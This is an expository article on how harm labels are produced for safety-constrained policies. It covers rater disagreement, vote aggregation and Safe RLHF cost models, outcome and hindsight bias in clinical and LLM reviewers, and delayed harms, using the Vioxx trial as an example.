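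Part of this variation is related to who the raters are and what they believe. *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021) reports two online studies that compared raters' beliefs with their ratings of toxic language. More conservative raters, and those who scored high on a scale of racist beliefs, were less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic and more likely to rate posts in the African American English dialect as toxic. Averaging such ratings would make some posts look more harmful because of the dialect they are written in.

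Differences between groups can be statistically clear but small. *Exploring Cross-Cultural Differences in English Hate Speech Annotations* (2023) compared labels from raters in different countries with labels from randomly assembled groups. The random groups agreed on 81% of posts on average, with a standard deviation of 0.8 percentage points. Average agreement between pairs of countries was 2.62 standard deviations lower, or about two percentage points. The paper cites this gap as part of its evidence that culture influences the labels. The gap is unlikely to be due to chance, but it is small compared with the roughly 19% of posts on which even the random groups disagreed.

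Agreement also depends on which posts are rated. For *HateCheck* (2020), a set of test cases for hate speech classifiers, ten trained raters reached a kappa of 0.93 on 3,901 short texts that the researchers had written to be clear-cut. In *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026), raters sorted real posts into hateful, offensive and neutral, and kappa was 0.50, which is still higher than clinicians often reach when judging preventability. For scams, kappa was only 0.25 even though the raters gave matching answers on more than 97% of posts, because scams are rare and chance alone would produce most of those matches.

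### Do language models settle the matter?

A platform could ask a language model for the label and get the same answer every time, or almost every time, but different models give different answers. In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026), models were tested on *BeaverTails*, a dataset of chatbot answers with safety labels. Every pair of models, including pairs from the same family, gave different labels to 10% to 20% of the samples, so choosing another model would change thousands of labels.

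*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compares each model with one human coder at a time and uses the remaining coders to identify the texts that people disagree on. On those texts, the models agree much less with the human coder and also less with each other. The paper concludes that much of the disagreement comes from ambiguity in the text or the instructions. That seems right, although people and models can also make more mistakes on difficult texts.

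Models can also apply different standards to posts about different groups. *Rating the Raters* (2026) estimates how readily each model calls a comment hateful, and whether this changes with the group that the comment targets. It found a statistically significant shift in 82 of the 126 combinations of model and targeted group that it tested. With enough comments even tiny shifts become significant, so the count doesn't measure how many matter in practice. But it is enough to reject the assumption that a model's errors are the same for every group.

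### Slips, unclear guidelines and different values

Raters can disagree for several reasons, and each needs a different remedy. A rater may misread a post or click the wrong button, and more ratings will average out these mistakes. The guidelines may not explain whether quoting an insult to criticize it counts as using it, and clearer guidelines will help with that. Two people may also understand both the post and the guidelines but still differ about how much offense is acceptable in a joke, and neither more ratings nor clearer guidelines will make them agree.

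Having the same people rate the same posts again a few weeks later helps separate these causes. Suppose each rater repeats their own earlier answer on 90% of posts. If careless slips were the only source of disagreement, two different raters would also match on about 90%. If they match on only 70%, the 20-point gap comes from stable differences between them. If clarifying the guidelines then raises agreement between raters to 85%, about 15 of those points came from the guidelines, and the other 5 probably reflect values.

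Raters may also disagree consistently because some know things that others don't. A rater who doesn't know a coded insult will call it harmless every time, and so will a rater who knows it and finds it funny. Explaining the insult to both and asking again would reveal the difference. Raters who remember their first answer will also look more consistent than they are.

This test seems to be rare, though it is useful. *An Information Retrieval Approach to Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (2021) recommends checking whether raters are consistent with themselves, especially where people can reasonably disagree. The researchers knew of no earlier hate speech study that had done so. Aroyo and colleagues collected over a hundred ratings per conversation, but acknowledge that more work is needed to separate sincere differences in belief from rater error and poor task design. Collecting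 one rating from each of a hundred people shows how divided they are, but not how many would give the same answer if asked again later.

Changes in reviewer training can shift the measured harm rate even if the posts stay the same. On Instagram, the estimated share of views that went to content with nudity or sexual activity rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11% in late 2025. Meta attributes the apparent rise to better reviewer training and new review procedures, which changed how reviewers labeled the samples. Under a budget of 0.08%, the change in labeling would have moved Instagram from compliance to violation.

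### One post, ten raters

Suppose ten raters read the joke with the coded insult. Four belong to the minority it targets, and three of these four call it harmful. The other six raters call it harmless. Suppose also that 100 of every 1,000 posts get these same votes, that everyone calls the other 900 harmless, and that the budget allows an average cost of 0.05 per post. A post has a cost only if the platform leaves it up.

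| How to combine the votes | Cost label | Average cost if all posts stay up | What the budget requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 0 | 0 | Nothing |
| Average of all ten raters | 0.3 | 0.03 | Nothing |
| Average of the targeted group | 0.75 | 0.075 | Removing at least 34 of the 100 posts |

The budget is 0.05 in every row, but what it limits depends on the labeling method, so a company that changes its method and keeps the same budget changes its safety standard. With majority votes, the budget limits the share of posts that most raters call harmful, so the platform could leave up any number of these jokes. With the average of all ten raters, it limits the chance that a randomly chosen rater objects to a randomly chosen post, and the platform could leave up 166 jokes per 1,000 posts. With the targeted group's average, the platform could leave up 66 per 1,000.

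The label can also reverse a decision about a single post. If leaving the joke up earns a reward of 1 and the multiplier λ is 2, the adjusted reward is 1 under majority vote, 0.4 under the average and −0.5 under the targeted group's average. Only the last would lead the policy to remove the joke.

Majority vote usefully ignores isolated slips. If one careless rater in ten clicks "harmful" on a recipe, the label stays at 0. But majority vote also ignores the minority raters, however consistent they are. The average keeps some of that information, although the labels of ten of these jokes add up to the same total as those of three posts that everyone calls harmful. The average also depends heavily on who is in the pool. If the opinions stayed the same but only one rater in ten belonged to the minority, the average would fall from 0.3 to 0.075.

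The targeted group's average doesn't depend on its share of the pool, and its members probably understand the insult better than anyone else. But the sample is tiny. With three votes out of four, a 95% confidence interval for the share of the whole group that would object runs from 19% to 99%. A platform would need many more raters from each group. It would also have to decide which group a post targets, and people disagree about that too.

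### Estimating each rater's reliability

Another approach is to give more weight to better raters. The standard method comes from the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene, who developed it in 1979 for cases where several clinicians assess the same patient. Each post has a true label that nobody observes, and each rater has a sensitivity and a false positive rate. The Dawid–Skene method estimates all of these together:

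1. Take the majority vote as a provisional label for each post.
2. Compare each rater's votes with these labels to estimate that rater's sensitivity and false positive rate.
3. Use the estimates to recalculate the probability that each post is harmful.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers settle.

Step 3 starts with the odds that a typical post is harmful and multiplies them by one factor for each vote:

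factor = chance of this vote if the post is harmful / chance of this vote if it is harmless

Suppose that 10% of posts are harmful and that all ten raters have a sensitivity of 80% and a false positive rate of 10%. Each "harmful" vote multiplies the odds that a post is harmful by 0.8 / 0.1 = 8, and each "harmless" vote multiplies them by 0.2 / 0.9 = 0.22. With three "harmful" votes and seven "harmless" votes, the probability that the joke is harmful is about 0.2%.

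Now suppose that the six raters from outside the minority usually miss this coded insult, with a sensitivity of 20% and a false positive rate of 5% on posts like this one. Their "harmless" votes are then weak evidence, and the probability rises to 82% with the same votes.

The method can't detect this from the votes because it in effect treats agreement with the consensus as reliability. If the six outsiders routinely miss the insult, step 1 labels most such posts harmless, and step 2 counts the minority raters' objections as false positives. Those raters' votes then lose weight on every post, including the ones where their objections were correct.

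It also assumes that a rater has the same error rates on every post, which is hard to reconcile with the shifting standards that *Rating the Raters* found in models. And it assumes that raters make mistakes independently once we know the true label. That is doubtful here too, because three members of the same minority may object to a post because of the same word. Their votes are then closer to one piece of evidence than three. Treating them as independent multiplies the odds by 512, when the right factor could be as low as 8.

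More elaborate versions can relax both assumptions, but none can help if the raters disagree about values, because then there is no hidden true label to recover. The method works well for finding careless raters and much less well for deciding whether a joke goes too far.

### Choosing a jury

*Jury Learning* (2022) makes the choice of raters explicit. A model learns to predict how each rater in a dataset would rate a comment. A moderator then specifies the makeup of a jury, and the model combines the predicted ratings of jurors who match it. In a test, 18 moderators of online communities composed juries for classifying toxic comments. Their juries were more diverse than the original pool of raters, and this changed 14% of the classifications. The model's predictions of individual ratings were off by 0.62 points on average, compared with 1.05 for a standard model that predicts one rating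 for everyone.

Suppose the model correctly predicts that jurors from the minority each have a 75% chance of objecting to the coded insult, and everyone else has a 0% chance. A jury of twelve with three members from the minority would produce about two votes for "harmful", and an expected majority would require nine such members. The moderator who picks the jury therefore more or less picks the label, though other people can at least see that choice and argue with it. With an ordinary majority vote, whoever recruited the raters made the same choice, perhaps without noticing.

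The main risk is that the result will look more precise than it is, because the jurors never read the post and the model may predict their reactions partly from demographic traits. In the example, one of the four minority raters saw no harm in the joke. A model that learned only the group's usual reaction would wrongly predict that this rater would object.

### A separate limit for each group

A constrained policy can have more than one budget. Instead of combining everyone's ratings, a platform can calculate a cost for each group and require:

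average cost for group g ≤ d_g  for every group g

Each group's limit then gets its own multiplier λ, which rises only while that group's cost exceeds the limit. This prevents low costs for most users from hiding a high cost for a few.

Whether a separate limit for the minority works depends on which posts go into the average. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 posts mention the minority, and that 20 of these contain the insult, each with a cost of 0.75 from the group's own raters. The group's average cost is 0.015 over all 1,000 posts, which is within a budget of 0.05. It rises to 0.075 if only the 200 posts that mention the group are counted, and the platform then has to remove at least seven of the 20 to meet the budget. The narrower average seems closer to the purpose of a separate limit.

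Using group limits also requires deciding which groups should get one. If any set of like-minded raters could have a limit, the raters in *Annotators with Attitudes* who objected to African American English could use theirs to remove other people's ordinary speech. A platform could grant limits only to the people a post targets, and set a further limit on wrongful removals to protect speakers. But with many limits, there may be no policy that meets them all, and someone would still have to decide whose limit to relax.

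### One written standard or many opinions?

The best argument for a single written standard is that users need to know in advance what they may post. If a label depends on which ten people saw the post, two people who post the same joke can get different treatment, and neither can point to a rule in an appeal. A written standard applies to both, and critics can read it, courts can review it, and the platform can revise it openly. It also protects unpopular speakers from raters who dislike them, and makes it harder for an organized group to change the labels by volunteering as raters. A budget also needs a fixed definition of what counts, and 5% of posts violating a published rule is a clearer limit than 5% of posts bothering somebody.

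Models may make such a standard easier to apply. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026) gave three models the same detailed written definitions and compared their labels with those of three human annotators on conversations from a safety benchmark. The models were unanimous more often than the humans in all three categories of harm, though unanimous models can still be wrong. In 91 cases the majority of models and the majority of humans disagreed about the user's intent, and the researchers traced some of the differences to systematic human mistakes, such as reacting to surface signs of harm. When the definitions change, a model can use the new version immediately, whereas human annotators need retraining.

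One reason to keep the disagreement is that no later analysis can recover it from a single label. If a dataset contains only a 0 for the joke, nobody can tell whether ten people didn't mind it or three of the four people it insulted objected. Anyone who has the individual votes can still calculate a majority, an average or a group's average. Disagreement also shows where a policy should be cautious or ask a person. And the people who write the standard have views of their own. The experts and the crowd in the DICES study differed on a third of the conversations, and a standard based on either group's judgments would make that group's view the definition of harm.

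These arguments concern different stages, so a platform can accept most of both. It can store every vote, along with whatever raters agree to disclose about themselves, and publish one rule for turning votes into a decision, which could, for example, give extra weight to the people a post targets. Choosing the rule is still a value judgment, but outsiders can recalculate the labels under a different rule and see how many change. A written definition is probably enough for plain scams and content that is itself a crime.

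### From harm labels to a constrained text policy

*Safe RLHF* (2023) uses human harm labels to train a constrained policy. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a language model on people's preferences between its answers. In *Safe RLHF*, raters compared answers for helpfulness and, separately, for harmlessness. The helpfulness comparisons trained a reward model, and the harmlessness comparisons, along with a label of harmful or harmless for each answer, trained a cost model. The language model is the policy, a prompt is the state, and an answer is the action.

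For two answers, of which raters found the first more harmful, training the cost model C minimizes:

−log σ(C₁ − C₂) − log σ(s₁C₁) − log σ(s₂C₂)

Here σ converts any number into a value between 0 and 1, and s is +1 for an answer labeled harmful and −1 for one labeled harmless. The first term gives the more harmful answer a higher cost. The other two push the costs of harmful answers above zero and those of harmless answers below it. The policy then maximizes reward while a Lagrange multiplier keeps its average cost under a limit.

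Raters agreed more often when they judged helpfulness and safety separately. They agreed on 69.00% of comparisons for helpfulness and 66.53% for safety, compared with 61.65% when a single preference had to cover both. So part of the disagreement under the single question came from having to weigh a useful answer against a safe one. Raters still disagreed about safety on about a third of the pairs. If random choices would match half the time, 66.53% agreement corresponds to a kappa of only about 0.33.

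If we fit the cost model C to individual votes using only the harmful-or-harmless terms, its best value for an answer that a share p of raters call harmful is log(p / (1 − p)). An answer that three out of ten raters call harmful gets a cost of −0.85, which counts as a credit because it is below zero. With a limit of zero on the average cost, four such answers would offset one that 95% of raters call harmful, which has a cost of 2.94. A cost that couldn't go below zero would prevent this.

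Later work kept the separate labels. *PKU-SafeRLHF* (2024), a follow-up dataset, has separate preferences for helpfulness and harmlessness and was also used to train a cost model. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) objects to training cost models on comparisons for two reasons. The model must give one answer a higher cost even when both are harmless, and when raters rank k answers, there are k(k − 1)/2 comparisons but only k labels of harmful or harmless. The second reason is weak when raters compare only pairs, because comparisons outnumber labels only when raters rank four or more answers at once. The paper replaces the cost model with one that learns directly from labeled examples.

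*Safe RLHF-V* (2025) extends the method to images and publishes its scoring rules for harmlessness. A plain refusal such as "I can't answer this question" should get 0 unless it offers a next step or some other way to reduce harm. Scores of 2 or 3 are only for answers that explain the danger in detail. These rules reward more useful refusals, but they also mark down curt refusals that harm nobody. This brings helpfulness back into the harmlessness label, although *Safe RLHF* had separated the two. Two raters who follow the rules perfectly could therefore agree on a score that no longer measures harm.

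## Does knowing the outcome distort the label?

Raters who judge a social media post usually see only the post, but people who review a hospital stay or a crash usually also know how it ended. This can distort the label in two ways. Suppose a driver pulls out into a slightly tight gap and another car hits them. Hindsight bias makes the crash seem easier to foresee, so a reviewer might put its chance at 30% when they would have said 5% before hearing about it. Outcome bias can lead even a reviewer who accepts the 5% to rate the decision lower than if the driver had got through safely.

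Most reviews of logs are prone to both, because people seldom look closely at a decision until something goes wrong. Companies report crashes to the regulator but not uneventful drives, and nurses screen hospital records for signs of a bad result. In the Dutch and Canadian studies of preventability, every patient had died, so the reviewers knew the outcome before they opened the chart.

### The same decision with two endings

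To measure outcome bias, researchers keep the decision fixed and change only the outcome. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, asked 20 students to rate medical decisions from 3 (clearly correct) to −3 (inexcusable). In one case, a physician goes ahead with a heart operation that relieves pain and adds five years to life expectancy but kills 8% of patients. The average rating was 0.85 when the patient survived and −0.05 when he died. Because the students knew the 8% figure in both versions, hindsight bias can't easily explain the gap. Across all matched pairs, students rated the successful version higher in 44% of comparisons, lower in 9%, and the same in 46%.

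The researchers asked eight of the students whether the outcome should count. Seven said no, but those seven showed the bias too. Four of the eight said they hadn't taken the outcome into account, yet all four had rated successes higher on average.

Outcome bias can even reverse the ranking of two decisions. In another of Baron and Hershey's experiments, a fellow student draws a card from a "mystery" deck, whose mix of red and black is unknown, and then switches to a deck that is half red. Each red card wins $20. Switching makes sense after a black card, which suggests that the mystery deck has fewer red cards, but not after a red one. Participants nevertheless preferred the student who switched after a red card and won again to the one who switched after a black card and lost again. Of the 29 who saw two wins, 13 became more willing to let that student choose for them and one became less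 willing. Of the 29 who saw two losses, three became more willing and 12 became less willing.

In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) repeated the heart operation case with 692 people online, each of whom saw only one ending. The average rating was 1.78 after a success and 0.68 after a failure. The gap was 1.10 standard deviations when a physician made the decision and 0.77 when the patient did. Unlike Baron and Hershey's students, most of these participants thought the outcome should count. Only 44 said it definitely or probably shouldn't, and even they gave successes higher ratings. A company that hires labelers online therefore can't assume they share its view of whether outcomes should count.

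Experts show the same pattern. Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991), in *Effect of outcome on physician judgments of appropriateness of care*, had 112 anesthesiologists review 21 cases of harm under anesthesia. The researchers wrote a second version of each case, changing only whether the injury was temporary or permanent. Reviewers rated the care appropriate about 30 percentage points less often when the injury was permanent.

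Van Sassen, Mamede and colleagues (2025), in *Does Knowledge of Clinical Case Outcome Influence Supervisor Evaluation of Resident Clinical Reasoning?*, tested 62 supervisors of trainee general practitioners in Rotterdam. In one of six cases, a trainee treats a breathless patient for pneumonia without considering a blood clot in the lung, and the patient either recovers or turns out to have had a clot. On a scale of 1 to 10, the supervisors gave the reasoning in the six cases an average of 6.26 after good outcomes and gave the same reasoning 5.25 after bad ones. The usual Dutch pass mark is 6, so the bad outcomes lowered the average from a pass to a fail.

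None of these experiments included reviewers who didn't know the ending. Plaum, Visser and colleagues (2024), in *Using case vignettes to study the presence of outcome, hindsight, and implicit bias*, did include such a group. They gave 191 Dutch physicians four cases, each with a bad ending, a good ending or none. Ratings fell significantly after a bad ending in three of the four:

| | Bad ending | No ending | Good ending |
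|---|---|---|---|
| Abdominal pain: care rated adequate | 44% | 84% | 88% |
| Abdominal pain: estimated chance of a bad outcome | 32% | 15% | 20% |
| Trauma: care rated adequate | 9% | 31% | 43% |
| Trauma: estimated chance of a bad outcome | 44% | 32% | 32% |
| Chest pain: care rated adequate | 5% | 8% | 24% |
| Chest pain: estimated chance of a bad outcome | 62% | 49% | 38% |

The estimated chances of a bad outcome show hindsight bias. The ratings of care probably reflect both hindsight bias and outcome bias, since a physician who thinks a bad outcome was likely has more reason to criticize the care.

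Suppose a log covers 100 patients who received the care in the abdominal pain case, and ten of them did badly. By these figures, reviewers who didn't know the outcomes would call the care inadequate for 16 patients. Reviewers who did know would criticize it for about six of the ten patients who did badly and 11 of the 90 who did well. The total would hardly change, but a patient who did badly would be almost five times as likely to get a cost label as one who did well, even though they all received the same care. If the hospital reviewed only the ten bad outcomes, it would find inadequate care in more than half of the charts it read and give the other 90 patients a cost of 0 by default.

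### When the effect disappears or reverses

In Plaum and colleagues' fourth case, a patient with a headache received excellent care, and the ending made no significant difference to the ratings. Physicians put the chance of a bad outcome at 7% to 8% whatever they had read about how the case ended. The researchers suggest that everyone recognized the bad outcome as rare, and that the bias may be stronger when care is worse. A single case can't establish this, but if it is true, knowing the ending distorts ratings most for the charts that most need review.

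Knowing the outcome may distort some judgments more than others. Hadjioannou, Lewis and colleagues (2022), in *A Qualitative Study Exploring the Role of Hindsight Bias*, asked groups of doctors to discuss a patient's risk and told them halfway through that the case had ended in suicide, homicide or no incident. In preliminary results from ten participants, the doctors kept the treatment plans they had favored but read the case differently. After hearing of a homicide, for example, they pointed to passages about danger to others that they had paid less attention to before. Asking reviewers before they learn the outcome what they would have done may therefore give a steadier label than asking them afterward how good the care was.

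Hindsight bias can also reverse when the bad outcome happens to the person judging it. *Older and younger adults' hindsight bias after positive and negative outcomes* (Groß and Bayen, 2021) describes an experiment in which people who lost money on a risky, fictitious stock purchase rated the loss as less foreseeable afterward than before. Thinking "I didn't see it coming" can protect people from blaming themselves for something they partly controlled. Other studies of personal setbacks found stronger hindsight bias, so the direction is hard to predict. Still, safety drivers who label their own takeovers may make different errors from outsiders who watch the video.

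### What an outcome can teach

Reviewers are sometimes right to consider the outcome, and Baron and Hershey describe two such cases. If a reviewer doesn't know what the decision-maker knew, a bad result is some evidence that there were warning signs. And if nobody knows the risk of an action, each result helps estimate it for next time.

Suppose a reviewer thinks a new kind of left turn leads to a crash either 1% or 10% of the time, with both equally likely. The estimated risk is then 5.5%. One crash raises it to 9.2%, because a crash is ten times as likely if the higher figure is correct. One safe turn would instead lower it only to 5.3%. The cost label for such turns should take the crash into account, but the driver shouldn't be blamed for not knowing the 9.2% estimate beforehand. In the heart operation case, by contrast, everyone already knew the risk, so the patient's death added no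 information about it.

Knowing the outcome can also reveal harm that wasn't apparent at first. Suppose an AI shopping assistant wrongly says that a television has a certain feature. The customer may rate the chat highly right away and much lower after the television arrives. *RLHS* (2025) therefore shows evaluators a simulated future before they give feedback. In simulations of three advisory tasks and in experiments with people, training on this feedback served users significantly better than training on immediate feedback, and satisfaction stayed high. However, the simulated consequences have to be realistic, and *RLHS* notes that a simple simulation may not be enough for long processes with many stages.

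### Labels on results and labels on conduct

Whether a labeler should know the ending depends on the question that the label answers:

| Question | Should the labeler know the ending? | Main use |
|---|---|---|
| Did harm occur? | Yes | Comparing the harm rate with a budget |
| How risky is this kind of action? | Yes, for a fair sample of good and bad endings | Estimating the cost of similar actions |
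| Was the decision reasonable at the time? | No | Marking near misses, choosing examples to imitate, judging staff |
| Would another decision have avoided the harm? | Only after judging the decision | Training on counterfactual harm |

A budget limits average cost, so it works well with labels based on outcomes, provided the harm happens often enough to count. Good and bad luck even out over many episodes, so no one has to assign blame.

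A label on conduct can also mark a blind overtake on an empty road as unsafe, but reviewers need to assign it without knowing the outcome. If they know the outcome, the label partly reflects it, and they may assign a cost to an unlucky driver for a decision they would accept from a lucky one.

Preventability combines the two kinds of question, since the reviewer has to know about the injury and then judge the decision as if the injury hadn't happened yet. It seems better to collect two labels, first one on the decision and then one on the result.

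### Which remedies work?

Telling reviewers to ignore the outcome is the simplest remedy, but it is unreliable. In Baron and Hershey's study and its replication, even people who thought the outcome shouldn't count showed the bias. An instruction can still have some effect, since Salmen, Ermark and Fiedler (2022), in *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias*, found that people who already knew an outcome gave it a lower probability when asked to judge from the earlier point of view.

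Hiding the outcome from reviewers works better. In Plaum and colleagues' study, physicians who didn't know the outcome of the abdominal pain case were nearly twice as likely to accept the care as those who saw a bad outcome. Hiding the outcome can also make reviewers stricter. In the chest pain case, 24% of physicians accepted the poor care after seeing a good outcome, but only 8% did when they didn't know the outcome. Simulated results of the alternatives need to be hidden too, because Baron and Hershey's students tended to rate a choice between gambles lower if they learned that the rejected option would have paid more.

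In a real chart, hiding the ending takes more than removing the last page. A better method is to cut the record off at the moment of decision, but this fails if someone wrote the earlier parts of the record later. Zhu, Li and Mao (2026), in *Where Does Hindsight Enter Clinical Agent Benchmarks?*, measured how much such text can give away. They took 1,053 emergency admissions from MIMIC and asked four language models to pick the diagnosis from 50 groups, using different descriptions of the same patient:

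| What the models read | Correct diagnoses |
|---|---|
| Arrival record plus earlier medical history | 25.4% |
| Summary of the period before admission, written by a model from the hospital record | 39.7% |
| History section of the discharge summary | 45.3% |

The last two describe the patient before the diagnosis, but they draw on notes written after it. Deleting the names of diagnoses didn't reduce the gaps. Words such as "melena", the black stool caused by internal bleeding, still hinted at the diagnosis. A patient may well have mentioned black stool on arrival, but MIMIC has no notes from the emergency physician that would confirm this. Zhu and colleagues therefore treat the gaps as an upper bound on the effect of hindsight.

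For a cost label, this means that a reviewer who judges a dose given at 18:25 should see only what staff had entered by then. But if a doctor noticed something at the bedside and wrote it down the next day, the cutoff removes it, and a well-founded decision may look reckless. A second reviewer can limit this problem by reading the full record and judging only whether the first reviewer lacked an important fact. *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* (2026), which audits the intermediate decisions of clinical AI systems, divides the work in a similar way. A separate check uses later evidence to distinguish invented facts from facts that became available only later, but it doesn't score the quality of care.

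Reviewing cases that ended well uncovers poor care that happened to do no harm. Plaum and colleagues recommend it for that reason, although they didn't test it. Their chest pain results suggest that it won't remove outcome bias if reviewers can see how each case ended. But mixing good and bad outcomes makes it much easier to hide how a case ended, because if reviewers know that every case ended badly, removing the outcome from the chart doesn't hide it.

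Questions about process seem to be a weak remedy for outcome bias. In van Sassen and colleagues' study, the supervisors wrote feedback on each trainee and then scored the case again. About 97% of their comments concerned the process, yet the scores didn't change significantly. This shows that reviewers can write almost entirely about process while the outcome still affects the score, although the study didn't test a fixed questionnaire. Aiyer and colleagues cite a more encouraging experiment, in which drawing raters' attention to the decision-maker's intentions before the rating reduced outcome bias.

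### Language models as labelers

Knowing the outcome can also distort a language model's judgment. *Lessons from Luck* (Nakayashiki, 2026) tested 11 models on a simple task with two tools, one clearly more reliable than the other. A model read about a run in which the more reliable tool had failed by chance, and wrote a lesson for the future. A new session of the same model then received the lesson along with the full record of both tools' reliability, and chose a tool for the next run. These sessions picked the less reliable tool 11.6% of the time, compared with 0.4% when an irrelevant note replaced the lesson.

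Some of those choices may be defensible, because a recent failure can be a sign of a fault that hasn't been fixed. The effect was about four percentage points when the record included a statement that failures were independent, and 18 when it didn't. It was clear in six models and small or absent in the other five, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol. On average, a lucky success by the worse tool made almost no difference, so the effect came mostly from unlucky failures.

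Nakayashiki also tested two remedies. Adding three sentences that told the model to judge the decision by what was known beforehand lowered the rate from 11.6% to 7.5%. Using the same neutral instruction after successes and failures, and letting the model say that nothing needed to change, lowered it to 3.1%. Neither remedy reduced the harm enough in every affected model to meet the standard Nakayashiki had set in advance.

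Work on models as judges gives further reason for caution. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) lists "fallacy oversight" as a known bias, in which a judge overlooks faulty reasoning steps and considers only whether the final result is correct. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) examines a related problem, the influence of earlier scores. It tested remedies on only one combination of model and task, and neither an explicit warning nor step-by-step reasoning reduced that influence.

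Models have one advantage over human reviewers, who can't forget an ending they have heard. In a new session, a model given only the early part of a chart won't have the ending, unless the case was in its training data. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (Jhang, 2026) compares a model's predictions without the outcome to its predictions after learning it, with and without an instruction to set it aside. A hospital could check its own labeler in a similar way by giving it the same 100 charts three times, with the real ending, the opposite ending and no ending. Labels on results should change with the ending, but any change in a label on conduct is a measured case of bias.

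## How are delayed and diffuse harms labeled?

Delayed and diffuse harms get a safety cost label of 0 by default. Some appear months after the decision, when the log has already ended. Others are spread so thinly over millions of people that no single case shows them.

### How long to watch

In a log, "no harm yet" looks exactly like "no harm". Suppose a treatment harms some patients and the harm takes 60 days on average to appear. If the delays follow an exponential distribution, in which the chance that a pending harm appears is the same every day, the share that is visible after t days is:

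share visible = 1 − exp(−t / 60)

A 30-day window therefore catches 39% of the harms. If the log records harm in 2% of cases, harm will eventually occur in about 5.1% (0.02 / 0.39). The treatment would seem to meet a 3% budget but would actually exceed it.

A policy can also look safer just because its harms take longer to appear. If another treatment harms the same 5.1% of patients after 120 days on average, the harm rate within the 30-day window is only 1.1%. A learner trained on these labels would estimate that switching treatments prevents almost half of the harm, when switching only postpones it.

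Catching 95% of the harms in the first example takes a 180-day window. The most recent six months of the log then have no complete labels, and the window picks up more harm that the treatment didn't cause. If 0.5% of patients suffer the same kind of injury each month for other reasons, the longer window adds about three percentage points to the measured harm rate.

### Cases that leave the record

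Survival models avoid a fixed window by using each case for as long as someone observed it. Suppose 1,000 patients start a treatment and 20 are harmed in the first month. Records for another 480 then end, and 10 of the remaining 500 patients are harmed in the second month. Dividing 30 harms by 1,000 patients gives 3%. A survival model instead multiplies the chances of getting through each month unharmed, 0.98 × 0.98, which gives a two-month harm rate of 4.0%.

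This assumes independent censoring, meaning that the 480 people who left had the same risk afterward as those who stayed. That is probably false for people who leave because they feel ill. TIMI (2024), a heart disease research group, describes a check that multiplies the later risk of those who left by exp(γ) and repeats the analysis for several values of γ. The two groups have the same risk when γ = 0. Raising γ to 0.69 doubles the risk for those who left, which increases the harm rate in the example to 4.9%.

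If the records show which kinds of patients tend to drop out of follow-up, weighting can correct for the resulting bias. Suppose a hospital treats 800 robust patients, of whom 20 are later harmed, and 200 frail patients, of whom 40 are. It follows 90% of the robust patients and half of the frail ones, and so sees 18 + 20 harms among 820 patients, or 4.6%. Counting each followed robust patient 1/0.9 times and each followed frail patient twice recovers the true rate of 60 in 1,000, or 6%. The weights work only if the frail patients the hospital lost resemble those it followed.

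*On treating right-censoring events like treatments* (2025) points out that an event that ends observation, such as deleting a study app, may also affect the outcome. If someone deletes a social media app because it makes them miserable, deleting it may end the harm. The harm rate that occurred then differs from the rate if everyone had kept the app, and an analyst has to choose which one the cost should measure.

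### Delayed-feedback models from advertising

Advertisers have a similar problem because people often buy something days after they click on an ad. Chapelle's 2014 model, which *Addressing Delayed Feedback for Continuous Training with Neural Networks in CTR prediction* (2019) describes, treats a click without a purchase as unlabeled instead of as a failure. One part of the model predicts the chance p that a purchase will ever happen, and another predicts the delay, using an exponential distribution. For harm, the chance that a case with no harm after t days will still turn out harmful is:

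p × exp(−t/m) / (1 − p + p × exp(−t/m))

Here m is the average delay. With p = 5% and m = 60 days, the chance of later harm is 4.3% after 10 days without harm, 3.1% after 30 and 0.3% after 180. These values can serve as fractional cost labels.

*A Nonparametric Delayed Feedback Model for Conversion Rate Prediction* (2018) drops the exponential assumption and learns the distribution of delays from the data. *A Feedback Shift Correction in Predicting Conversion Rates under Delayed Feedback* (2020) treats late purchases as mislabeled zeros and corrects for them by reweighting the training examples. But such methods often assume that delays follow the same pattern in training and in later use, as *Capturing Conversion Rate Fluctuation during Sales Promotions* (2023) notes. A new policy can break this assumption, for example if a lower dose does the same damage more slowly. If a log covers only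 six months, none of these models can learn from it about harms that take five years to appear.

### When did Vioxx become dangerous?

Rofecoxib, a painkiller that Merck sold as Vioxx, shows how hard it can be to date a delayed harm even in a large randomized trial. *Cardiovascular Events Associated with Rofecoxib in a Colorectal Adenoma Chemoprevention Trial* (Bresalier, Sandler and colleagues, 2005) reports a trial in which 2,586 people with a history of bowel polyps received either rofecoxib or a placebo every day for up to three years, mainly to test whether the drug prevented new polyps. Committees that didn't know who had taken the drug confirmed blood-clot events, mostly heart attacks and strokes, in 46 patients on rofecoxib and 26 on the placebo. The relative risk was 1.92, and Merck withdrew the drug in September 2004.

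Bresalier and colleagues also reported that the two groups had similar event rates for the first 18 months. An analyst who accepted this finding would give a three-month prescription a safety cost of 0. Merck's lawyers also relied on the finding when the company faced more than 10,000 lawsuits, according to CNN (2006).

The trial's follow-up gives reason to doubt the claim. The researchers counted events only during treatment and for 14 days after the last dose. In the rofecoxib group, 32% of patients stopped treatment early, compared with 25% in the placebo group. High blood pressure led 25 rofecoxib patients to stop, but only seven placebo patients. The researchers would not have counted a heart attack that one of those 25 had a month after stopping.

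In 2006 the *New England Journal of Medicine*, which had published the trial, issued a correction deleting the sentence about the first 18 months. HealthDay reports that the cardiologist Steven Nissen used newly released data to argue that the groups began to diverge within four to six months. According to NEJM Clinician (2006), the journal's statistical consultant found that the data couldn't show that a shorter course was safe. Merck stood by its original result.

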